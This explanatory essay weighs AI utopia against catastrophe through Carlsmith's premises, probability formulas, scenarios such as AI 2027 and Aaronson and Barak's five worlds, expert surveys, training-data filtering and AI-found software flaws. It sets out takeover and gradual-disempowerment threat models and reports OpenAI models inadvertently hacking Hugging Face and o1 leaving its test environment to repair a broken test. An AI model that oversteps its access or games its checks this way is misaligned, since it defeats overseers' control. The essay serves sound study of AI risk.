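In 2023 Altman and colleagues promised "astonishing" growth and improvements in the quality of life, and said that stopping superintelligence would itself be risky. Altman signed the *Statement on AI Risk* the same month. By then he plainly expected the technology he had warned about in 2015 to produce enormous benefits if people handled it well.

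In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He also noted that people were still dying of disease and that robots were not yet walking the streets. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, reported that Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and robots to take over building AI's infrastructure, which would make AI far cheaper. AI would then be improving its hardware as well as its software. If this worked, it would weaken the objection that slow manufacturing and construction must hold back an intelligence explosion.

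Between 2015 and 2025, Altman's tone changed far more than his estimate of AI's ability, which if anything rose. The word "gentle" in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" describes how the start of the change feels. A calm start is weak evidence about how much leverage later systems will have, because much of that leverage depends on decisions people haven't yet made.

### What four futures require

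The two forecasts don't depend equally on all six kinds of power. The table compares two futures in which people lose control with two in which they keep it.

| | Takeover by one superintelligence | Gradual disempowerment | Disease cured by specialised tools | Mass automation under the same rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Far above the best humans | Good enough, and cheap | Superhuman at a few tasks | Equal to a competent worker |
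| Generality | Wide, in one system | Wide, across many systems | Little | Wide, across many systems |
| Autonomy | High | Moderate and growing | Little | Moderate |
| Speed of improvement | Probably fast | Slow is enough | Slow is enough | Slow is enough |
| Copies | One may do | Very many | Few | Very many |
| Leverage | The AI seizes it | People hand it over | Only through medicine | Economic, not political |

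Takeover by one superintelligence is the most demanding of the four, because the system has to outwit people at many things at once, from hacking to persuasion, and get ahead of everyone who might stop it. Yudkowsky argues, in another passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that if an AI can improve itself faster than people can react, attempts to restrain or punish it will probably fail. If it improves more slowly, other AI systems of similar strength might help people resist. Amodei isn't confident that this balance would hold, because companies train their systems in similar ways and the systems might all go wrong in similar ways. Many copies with the same flaw could then be as dangerous as one machine far ahead of the rest.

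*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control passively, without a sudden leap in AI capability or a machine that plots to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and rulers need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people and may drift away from what people want. The danger is greatest when several institutions drift together, because people can then no longer use one to correct another, such as a government to restrain companies. Amadori and colleagues quote the paper's prediction that humans become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

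Others have described parts of the same mechanism. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call it the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich states whose rulers can get rich without an educated or productive population. Amodei adds that autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that some people refuse orders a drone would follow.

Cheap, mediocre AI would be enough to disempower people gradually. Once people depended on it, they might not be able to take back their jobs and decisions. People already depend this much on electricity, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that getting rid of it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. But dependence alone isn't disempowerment, because the electricity grid doesn't make people's decisions for them. Machines would also have to make important decisions, and people would have to fail, over many years, to correct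 the bad ones. Slow change would give people time to notice, but they may have little reason to act if every company that hands over another decision makes more money by doing so.

Curing disease might require much less powerful AI. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and it doesn't pursue goals of its own. Better tools like it could eventually help doctors cure most diseases. Amodei regards AlphaFold as a proof of principle, but his forecast relies on something more general, a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and directs experiments.

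He needs the virtual biologist because he expects results so soon. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. Fitting that progress into a decade would be extraordinary, but he also thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible, which would take almost 150 years at 2% a year. So he is counting on more than a faster version of ordinary progress. A more patient optimist could hope for the end of most disease without believing that AI will ever run anything. But the full abundance forecast also includes an end to poverty and drudgery, and a program that predicts proteins can't do manual work such as cleaning a hospital.

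Mass automation of work, including manual jobs such as mopping, has a partial precedent. Amodei notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now. The farmers' descendants found other work and kept their political rights. Amodei doubts workers will adapt so well this time, because AI could also do the new jobs they would otherwise move into.

Whether the same people would still rule after such a change depends on where ordinary people's influence comes from. If laws and elections are enough to protect that influence, automation could change everyone's daily life without changing the constitution. If their influence comes mainly from the economy's dependence on them, mass automation is an early stage of gradual disempowerment. Equally powerful AI could lead to either outcome, depending on how well institutions hold up.

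### One belief or several?

Amadori and colleagues identify three doctrines about AI. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or lose their power for good. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will do many or even most human jobs without overturning the basic economic and political order. The dominance and extinction doctrines include the same predictions about how capable AI will become and how quickly, but they differ on whether its operators can control it.

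That supports the idea of a shared premise, but dominance is not the same as utopia, since the winner might be a dictatorship. Hopes of abundance appear mostly under replacement, where Amadori and colleagues place Amodei's 2024 essay and a 2021 essay by Altman. If they are right, two of the best-known optimists don't hold the power premise when they write about abundance, and the two camps share much less than they seem to.

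Amodei's essay fits the replacement doctrine badly because it assumes far more than the doctrine allows. The doctrine excludes AI that makes technological breakthroughs by itself, but Amodei expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new techniques. He also writes that in the long run "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and he wants democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. Amadori and colleagues quote the essay in their discussion of dominance. They presumably placed it under replacement because Amodei doesn't predict that AI will overthrow anyone.

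The paper sorts quotations and isn't a survey, so it can't show how many people hold each view. Two of its authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and two work for the AI company Conjecture. In the 2026 conference version, Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit neatly into one doctrine. For instance, some who expect dominance also see a significant chance of catastrophe.

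Amodei uses one definition of powerful AI for both his hopes and his fears, so both rest on nearly the same belief. Across the two camps, beliefs overlap only in part. Prominent writers on both sides describe AI that can do most intellectual work, needs little supervision and runs in enormous numbers. They agree much less about how fast it will improve and how much leverage it will have. Some hopes, such as the patient optimist's, require hardly any of this.

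The difference affects how people should estimate the odds of doom. A sceptic who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of ever existing can give a takeover by one at most a 5% chance. But if the same sceptic sees a further 10% chance that cheap, unremarkable machines will gradually disempower everyone, the total chance of doom could be as high as 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the sceptic would also have to reject the idea that AI will have the weaker kind of power.

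## How one belief can support opposite forecasts

Three probabilities are enough to show how people who share the power premise can make opposite forecasts:

- P is the chance that AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.
- C is the chance that people keep control of it, if it does.
- G is the chance that people use it well and share the benefits, if they keep control.

Suppose that abundance requires all three things, and that losing control of such an AI is always a catastrophe. Then:

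chance of abundance = P × C × G

chance of catastrophe from lost control = P × (1 − C)

Someone who sets P at 0.5, C at 0.7 and G at 0.8 gets a 0.28 chance of abundance and a 0.15 chance of catastrophe. If impressive new AI systems persuade this person to raise P to 0.9, both chances nearly double. If the person then learns that the systems are good at evading the people who monitor them, and cuts C to 0.3, catastrophe becomes much more likely than abundance. The table also includes the two outcomes that neither formula covers.

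| | Abundance | Lost control | Control, but bad or unshared use | AI never that powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.5, C = 0.7, G = 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| P = 0.9, C = 0.7, G = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| P = 0.9, C = 0.3, G = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Dividing the chance of abundance by the chance of catastrophe gives C × G / (1 − C), which does not depend on P. Abundance is almost twice as likely as catastrophe in both rows where C is 0.7, even though their values of P are very different. So a person who learns only that AI will be more powerful than they thought has reason to be both more hopeful and more afraid, but no reason to change their mind about which outcome is more likely. Optimists who treat every impressive new model only as good news, and pessimists who treat it only as bad news, are each ignoring one of the outcomes it makes more likely.

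Abundance requires both control of AI and good use of it, while catastrophe requires only a loss of control. Even if people were certain to use AI well, C would have to be above 0.5 for abundance to be more likely than catastrophe. With G at 0.8, C has to be above about 0.56. But with C at 0.95 and G at 0.9, abundance is still about 17 times as likely as catastrophe.

### What the formulas leave out

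P and C are separate numbers in the formulas, but the same news can change both. A system that surprises its developers with its ability may also be harder for them to control. In the example, raising P from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the chance of abundance if C falls below about 0.39 at the same time. C could instead rise if more capable AI helps researchers solve alignment. Hope and fear should therefore rise together only when evidence of AI's power leaves C and G roughly unchanged.

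C also needs a time period. People would have to keep control for as long as the AI exists, and a 1% chance of losing it each year adds up to about 50% over 70 years. An optimist thinking about the next decade and a pessimist thinking about the next century could give C very different values without disagreeing.

P × (1 − C) does not cover every catastrophe. A dictatorship armed with superintelligence counts as bad use in the table, and gradual disempowerment by mediocre machines belongs in the last column. All three conditions are also matters of degree. For example, a country might use AI to cure most diseases and still leave half its people poor.

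### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Each percentage is his probability for a premise if all the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy (65%).
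2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in such ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

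The six numbers multiply to about 5%. Feasibility and incentives correspond to P and multiply to 52%. The three premises about how things go wrong correspond to 1 − C and multiply to about 10%. So in 2021 Carlsmith thought that powerful AI was about as likely as not by 2070, and that if people had it they would probably keep control until then. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of feasibility and incentives, the product would have risen only to 9.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about control as well.

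Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that adding premises tends to push the product down, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and struggle to fully imagine that all the earlier ones have come true. But using only a few premises can hide other steps that also have to happen. As a check, he estimated the chance that at least one premise would fail and got about 95%. The agreement between the two estimates is only partly reassuring, because he had tried to make them match.

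Carlsmith's chain shows why merely counting conditions is misleading. The formula for catastrophe has two factors, but he used six to describe much the same thing, and someone could divide good use into just as many. Avoiding catastrophe is also very different from reaching abundance, since Carlsmith's 95% includes every future in which nobody builds powerful AI.

### The futures in between

Anyone who asks whether AI will bring utopia or apocalypse has left out the last two columns of the table. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* (2023), the reader faces a magic button that has a tiny chance of solving all the world's problems and a similarly tiny chance of killing everyone. The author of the essay points out that nearly all the possible futures must then lie somewhere in between. That is correct, but only because the story makes both chances tiny. In the table's middle row,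 where P is 0.9, the futures in between make up only 23% of the total. The button shows that people should count the middling futures, and the size of P decides how much they count for. (The essay also quotes the writer Freddie deBoer's reason for expecting a low P, which is that the world mostly goes on as before.)

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak offered a longer menu in 2023. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, described five extreme cases and gave no probabilities:

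- In AI-Fizzle, AI runs out of steam and, like nuclear power, disappoints the people who expected most from it.
- In Futurama, AI matters as much as the industrial revolution, remains a tool and does far more good than harm.
- In AI-Dystopia, much the same technology brings surveillance and mass unemployment and enriches a tiny elite.
- In Singularia, AI systems improve themselves without human help and treat people as benevolent gods might.
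- In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AI wipes people out, through hostility or indifference.

These scenarios cover two levels of AI power, each with a good and a bad outcome. Futurama and AI-Dystopia differ mainly in how people use AI, which is what G measures. Aaronson and Barak add that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, as they already do about the present. G is therefore partly a judgement about what is good.

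Singularia is harder to fit into the formulas because it is abundance without human control. If B is the chance that an AI nobody controls is benevolent, the chance of abundance becomes P × (C × G + (1 − C) × B). Setting B at 0.1 in the table's most pessimistic row would raise abundance from 0.22 to 0.28 and lower catastrophe from 0.63 to 0.57. Carlsmith's 95% for his last premise suggests that B is small.

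Yudkowsky and Barak argued about this in the comments below the post. The name Paperclipalypse comes from a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with thousands of different desires would be just as deadly. He wrote that goals whose best outcome includes happy humans are so rare that nobody should expect to find them by accident. Barak replied that even a very intelligent AI would be unsure about the future, and so would have a reason to preserve other species in case they proved useful. That might be a reason to keep some humans alive, but it isn't a reason to make them rich or free.

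Many people choose a middling future when they can. In *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, 245 forecasters together gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia. More than half of the probability went to the first two, in which AI transforms society without replacing humans as the dominant species. However, forecasters have little reason to bet on Paperclipalypse, because nobody would be left to reward them for being right. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios with two endings each, and it allows for progress to level off, leaving AI systems that do only particular jobs.

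### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells one story with two endings. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its AI research, and its AI turns against it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain quickly deploys the AI anyway, and humanity is wiped out. In the "slowdown" ending, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the company learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful in both endings, but people keep control of it only in the "slowdown" ending.

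Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so the slowdown ending is not the abundance forecast. In the formulas, it avoids loss of control but fails at G. Both endings also contain superintelligence, so neither matches the forecast of a reader who thinks P is low.

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were trying to predict, not to recommend. In July 2026 they published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. They want the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). People would use the extra time to raise C and G by solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. In the plan, AI still becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

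### Do people who hope also fear?

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked the researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

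About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Since 64% of all respondents gave some weight to both extremes, most were neither pure optimists nor pure pessimists. However, 5% is a low threshold when respondents are dividing probability among five outcomes.

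This supports the formulas less than it seems to. Everyone had to assume very capable AI, which held something close to P fixed, so more hope left less room for fear. The optimists were less likely than respondents as a whole to give an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5% (48% against 58%). The answers do show that few researchers thought capable AI would determine the outcome by itself. The median was only 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, so a typical respondent probably expected something in between. In 2016 the medians had been 20% and 5%. A lower G would have that effect, because it reduces hope without changing the chance of losing control.

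A better test is to compare people who expect different things from AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 researchers' answers from the summer of 2024. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term the survey left undefined) is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This roughly fits the formulas, since belief in powerful AI went with both more fear and more enthusiasm. But the fear and the enthusiasm may have come from different people, and someone can want fast progress without expecting abundance.

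Only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. They also criticise the earlier survey for asking researchers to forecast extinction, which they think hides uncertainty and other concerns. The two results are compatible because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

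O'Donovan and colleagues also report a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. This was the largest group, and nearly twice the share among the public. But in another study, described in PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, both experts and the public tended to see the more beneficial uses of AI as less risky. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the affect heuristic.

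Under the formulas, people with more hope should also have more fear if they differ mainly over P, but less fear if they differ mainly over C. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who saw AI as a tool wanted AGI sooner and thought people had overstated the catastrophic risks. That looks like a disagreement about C, but 42% of the whole sample thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so the experts disagreed about timing too.

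Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the discussion began. AI researchers averaged 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

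Some forecasters now have a reason to raise P. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave chances of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI models later achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave only 9%, 7% and 20%. Grace and colleagues note that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts. If the superforecasters' estimate was low because their P was low, they should now raise that estimate, along with their hopes of abundance. If it was low because their C was high, AI's better test scores give them much less reason to change it.

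## Whether AI's benefits can be separated from its dangers

In the formulas of the previous section, a higher P makes both abundance and catastrophe more likely. This assumes that the AI that could deliver the benefits could also do the harm. If developers could build only the useful capabilities, abundance could become more likely without raising the risk of catastrophe.

The argument that they can't has three steps:

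1. The greatest benefits of AI require certain capabilities.
2. The same capabilities make great harm possible.
3. So nobody can have the benefits without some risk of the harm.

Ray Kurzweil argued this way in 2000, when he opposed giving up dangerous research.

The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds, because "some risk" could be very small. Kitchen knives can kill, for example, but almost nobody gives up cooking because of that risk. The size of the risk depends on who has the capability and what else they would need to do harm with it.

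The argument also fails if "the same capabilities" means something different in each premise. Curing cancer and starting an epidemic both require extensive knowledge of biology, but a cancer researcher may never need the part that a terrorist would want.

### Knowledge, skill and autonomy

Benefits and dangers might be inseparable because they share any of three things:

- Knowledge. Facts about how viruses infect cells help people design vaccines, and could help somebody make a virus worse.
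- Skill. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw in some software has to find it first, and so does a burglar who wants to get in through it.
- Autonomy. An AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts towards a goal without step-by-step direction, could run a research project for weeks. It could be just as persistent in pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have.

Knowledge and skill are dangerous mainly because people may misuse them, so they threaten G in the formulas. Autonomy threatens C because it can cause harm even when everyone involved means well.

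### Filtering hazardous biology out of a model

One way to separate benefits from dangers is to build many more specialised systems like AlphaFold, which helps medicine and couldn't take over anything.

But a specialised system can still be hazardous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that AI software for finding medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. A proposed molecule is still far from a weapon, because someone would have to make it. Even so, specialisation had removed the autonomy but not the hazardous knowledge. Specialisation also limits the benefits, since it rules out Amodei's "virtual biologist".

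Language models learn something about almost every subject because their training text is so broad. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing the hazardous part of that text would leave a model's other knowledge and abilities intact. The paper focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually try to make a model safe after training it, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with a copy can typically undo this with a few hundred steps of further training, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expected that a model that had never learned the material would be much harder to make dangerous.

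The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first searched each document for terms common in hazardous biology. In the main stage of training, the filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final stage, a strong filter removed 9.4% of the documents. A weaker filter, which sent suspicious documents to a second program to check their actual subject, removed only 5.0%. Filtering with both programs took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

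O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless subjects that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the standard version of this test, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while blind guessing would score about 25%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

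The filtered models also held up when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. That is more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

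This is direct evidence against the knowledge version of the argument, at least for small models. But O'Brien and colleagues also found an important gap in filtering: a filtered model could still use the answer when they gave it a passage containing it. Adding circuit breaking closed the gap, but none of the models withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied passages. However, a person who can find the right passage could also read it without any AI.

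The attack's 10,000 steps also took only about 17 hours on two chips. Collecting the text would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of 24,453 documents, and they cite an estimate that the documents and accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. An experiment on models this small can't rule out that a much more capable model could do without the text by working out the missing facts from the biology that the filter left in.

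It is also uncertain how much filtering would hurt medicine. To check that the filtered models still knew harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues tested them on high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous material. But the benefits and dangers are hardest to separate in those subjects, and a vaccine designer would want a model that knows virology well.

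O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own computers could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to users it trusts. The model's ability to use whatever information it is given, which is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, would then be an advantage. On this evidence, hazardous biological knowledge seems separable from AI's benefits with little loss to most people, though some researchers would have to ask for access.

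### Finding flaws in software

Filtering training data might work in biology because the hazardous facts appear in a small share of documents. In software, by contrast, finding flaws is part of being good at programming, and a model that couldn't do it would also be bad at checking its own code. After finding a flaw, an attacker writes a program to exploit it, while a defender writes a patch that every user then has to install.

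*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in the public catalogue of software flaws. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, and recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the influx to people using AI to search for flaws. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

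Even if the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number exploited doubles when the total doubles, from about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026. Attackers also still have time to exploit more. But many of these flaws had been in the software for years, where an attacker might have found them first, so a longer list doesn't mean that software has become less safe.

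The evidence on security flaws discovered by AI is mildly encouraging. In July, Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

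The best public record of what happens after an AI finds a flaw comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search open-source software. Anyone can read the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
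| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received reports about | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws has a patch. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. To get around this, it sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check.

VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities and so isn't a neutral judge, reads the same record more harshly. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes. Of these, 15 came after early September, while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws over the same period. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that 4,866 flaws were reported but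 not yet marked as fixed, which would make the share fixed about 4%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries labeled "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is probably the better measure of safety.

Some of the flaws counted as unpatched aren't real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

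Even after these deductions, AI is finding real flaws much faster than people are fixing them. If one model has found a flaw, the next can probably find it too. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), different people are already discovering the same flaws more often. From January 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days before it publishes the details of a serious flaw and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. The shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, who were already behind.

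### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies can't remove the dangerous uses of a model's cybersecurity skills, so they try to control who has access to them and when. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that the company would at first let only trusted testers use the strongest of these abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic vets security professionals before it relaxes Claude's restrictions for them.

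The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for the idea of developing protective technology before the technology it protects against. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, appealed to a similar idea in an August open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes them as saying "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses".

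A head start in software helps defenders because a patched flaw usually stays patched. But the protective technology and the threatening technology are the same model, so nobody can develop one before the other, and defenders can only use the model first. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that is still true, hospitals and water companies have about that long to install patches before anyone can download a model with the same skill, and no company can withdraw a model once people have copies.

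Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, is a harder case. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's researchers used Claude to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing documents digitally. They also found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither discovery affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was very good. The world is replacing its old algorithms with post-quantum ones, which should withstand quantum computers, and finding an attack on a candidate now could prevent its adoption.

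On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards. They had told the US government, and they are keeping their methods secret. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had planned. On 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Apple and Google had backed the government's call for everyone to make the transition quickly.

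Users cannot patch a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics. They have to replace the whole algorithm, which does not protect old messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. Secrecy also works less well than usual, because when the companies told defenders to move, they also told attackers that there was something to find. They could hardly have avoided this, since few organisations would rush through an expensive change without a reason. If two laboratories found such weaknesses at about the same time, a third probably will too, although the two did not say whether they had found the same ones.

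With a skill like this, people can separate the benefits from the dangers only for a while. Doing so requires them to complete years of maintenance in months and to trust a few companies to decide who gets the strongest models first.

### Tools instead of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the hack as inadvertent. Vetting users would not have prevented it, because no user asked for it. The models had the skill to break in and enough autonomy to do so.

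One way to avoid such accidents is to build AI that advises people and never acts. In 2012, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that the institute, which later became MIRI, had neglected this difference between a tool and an agent in its warnings. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was Google Maps. It planned routes far better than he could, but it only displayed them, and the driver decided whether to follow. Karnofsky suggested that much more intelligent software could work the same way. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and admitted that it had not yet answered this point clearly in writing.

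In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than tools because they can act for themselves and learn from what happens. A self-driving car, for instance, is more useful than a map to somebody who can't drive, and it gathers experience on every trip. The competitive pressure to build agents comes from customers who would rather have the work done than read advice about how to do it.

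*Tools want to become agents* adds another reason why a very capable tool might be turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The person could refuse, but they would be turning down what they had just been told was their best option, and a competitor might not refuse.

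Events have so far favoured Gwern's economic prediction. The leading companies all sell agents, and the length of the tasks that agents can finish is growing quickly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that companies build agents because users want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intended this. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. If this tendency is general, a developer can't get a very capable tool just by deciding not to build an agent. But one incident can't show how general the tendency is, and o1's developers were not trying to build a pure tool.

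This doesn't rule out tool AI, but it means tools will probably do less than agents, and nobody knows how much less. If a tool could deliver 90% of the medical benefit, many people would gladly give up the rest for safety, but they would be much harder to persuade if it could deliver only 10%.

Drexler, whose ideas for confining superhuman machines Vinge had rejected, proposed another design, Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. Many systems would each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could do everything that a general superintelligence could, including developing new services, but no single system would need broad goals of its own. An obvious worry is that somebody could assemble the services into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes a similar point about tools in general, but adds that the danger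 exists whichever kind of AI people build first, so it is no special reason to avoid tools. It quotes Drexler as saying that he doesn't dismiss worries about agents, and that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the fullest account of Bengio's version, Scientist AI. It would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an honest estimate of how uncertain each answer is. Ordinary agents learn by acting and being rewarded for the results, but Scientist AI's training would not depend on anything it did in the world, so it should have nothing to gain by influencing people. Bengio and his co-authors hope that it could speed up science, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and help researchers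 find ways to build superintelligence more safely.

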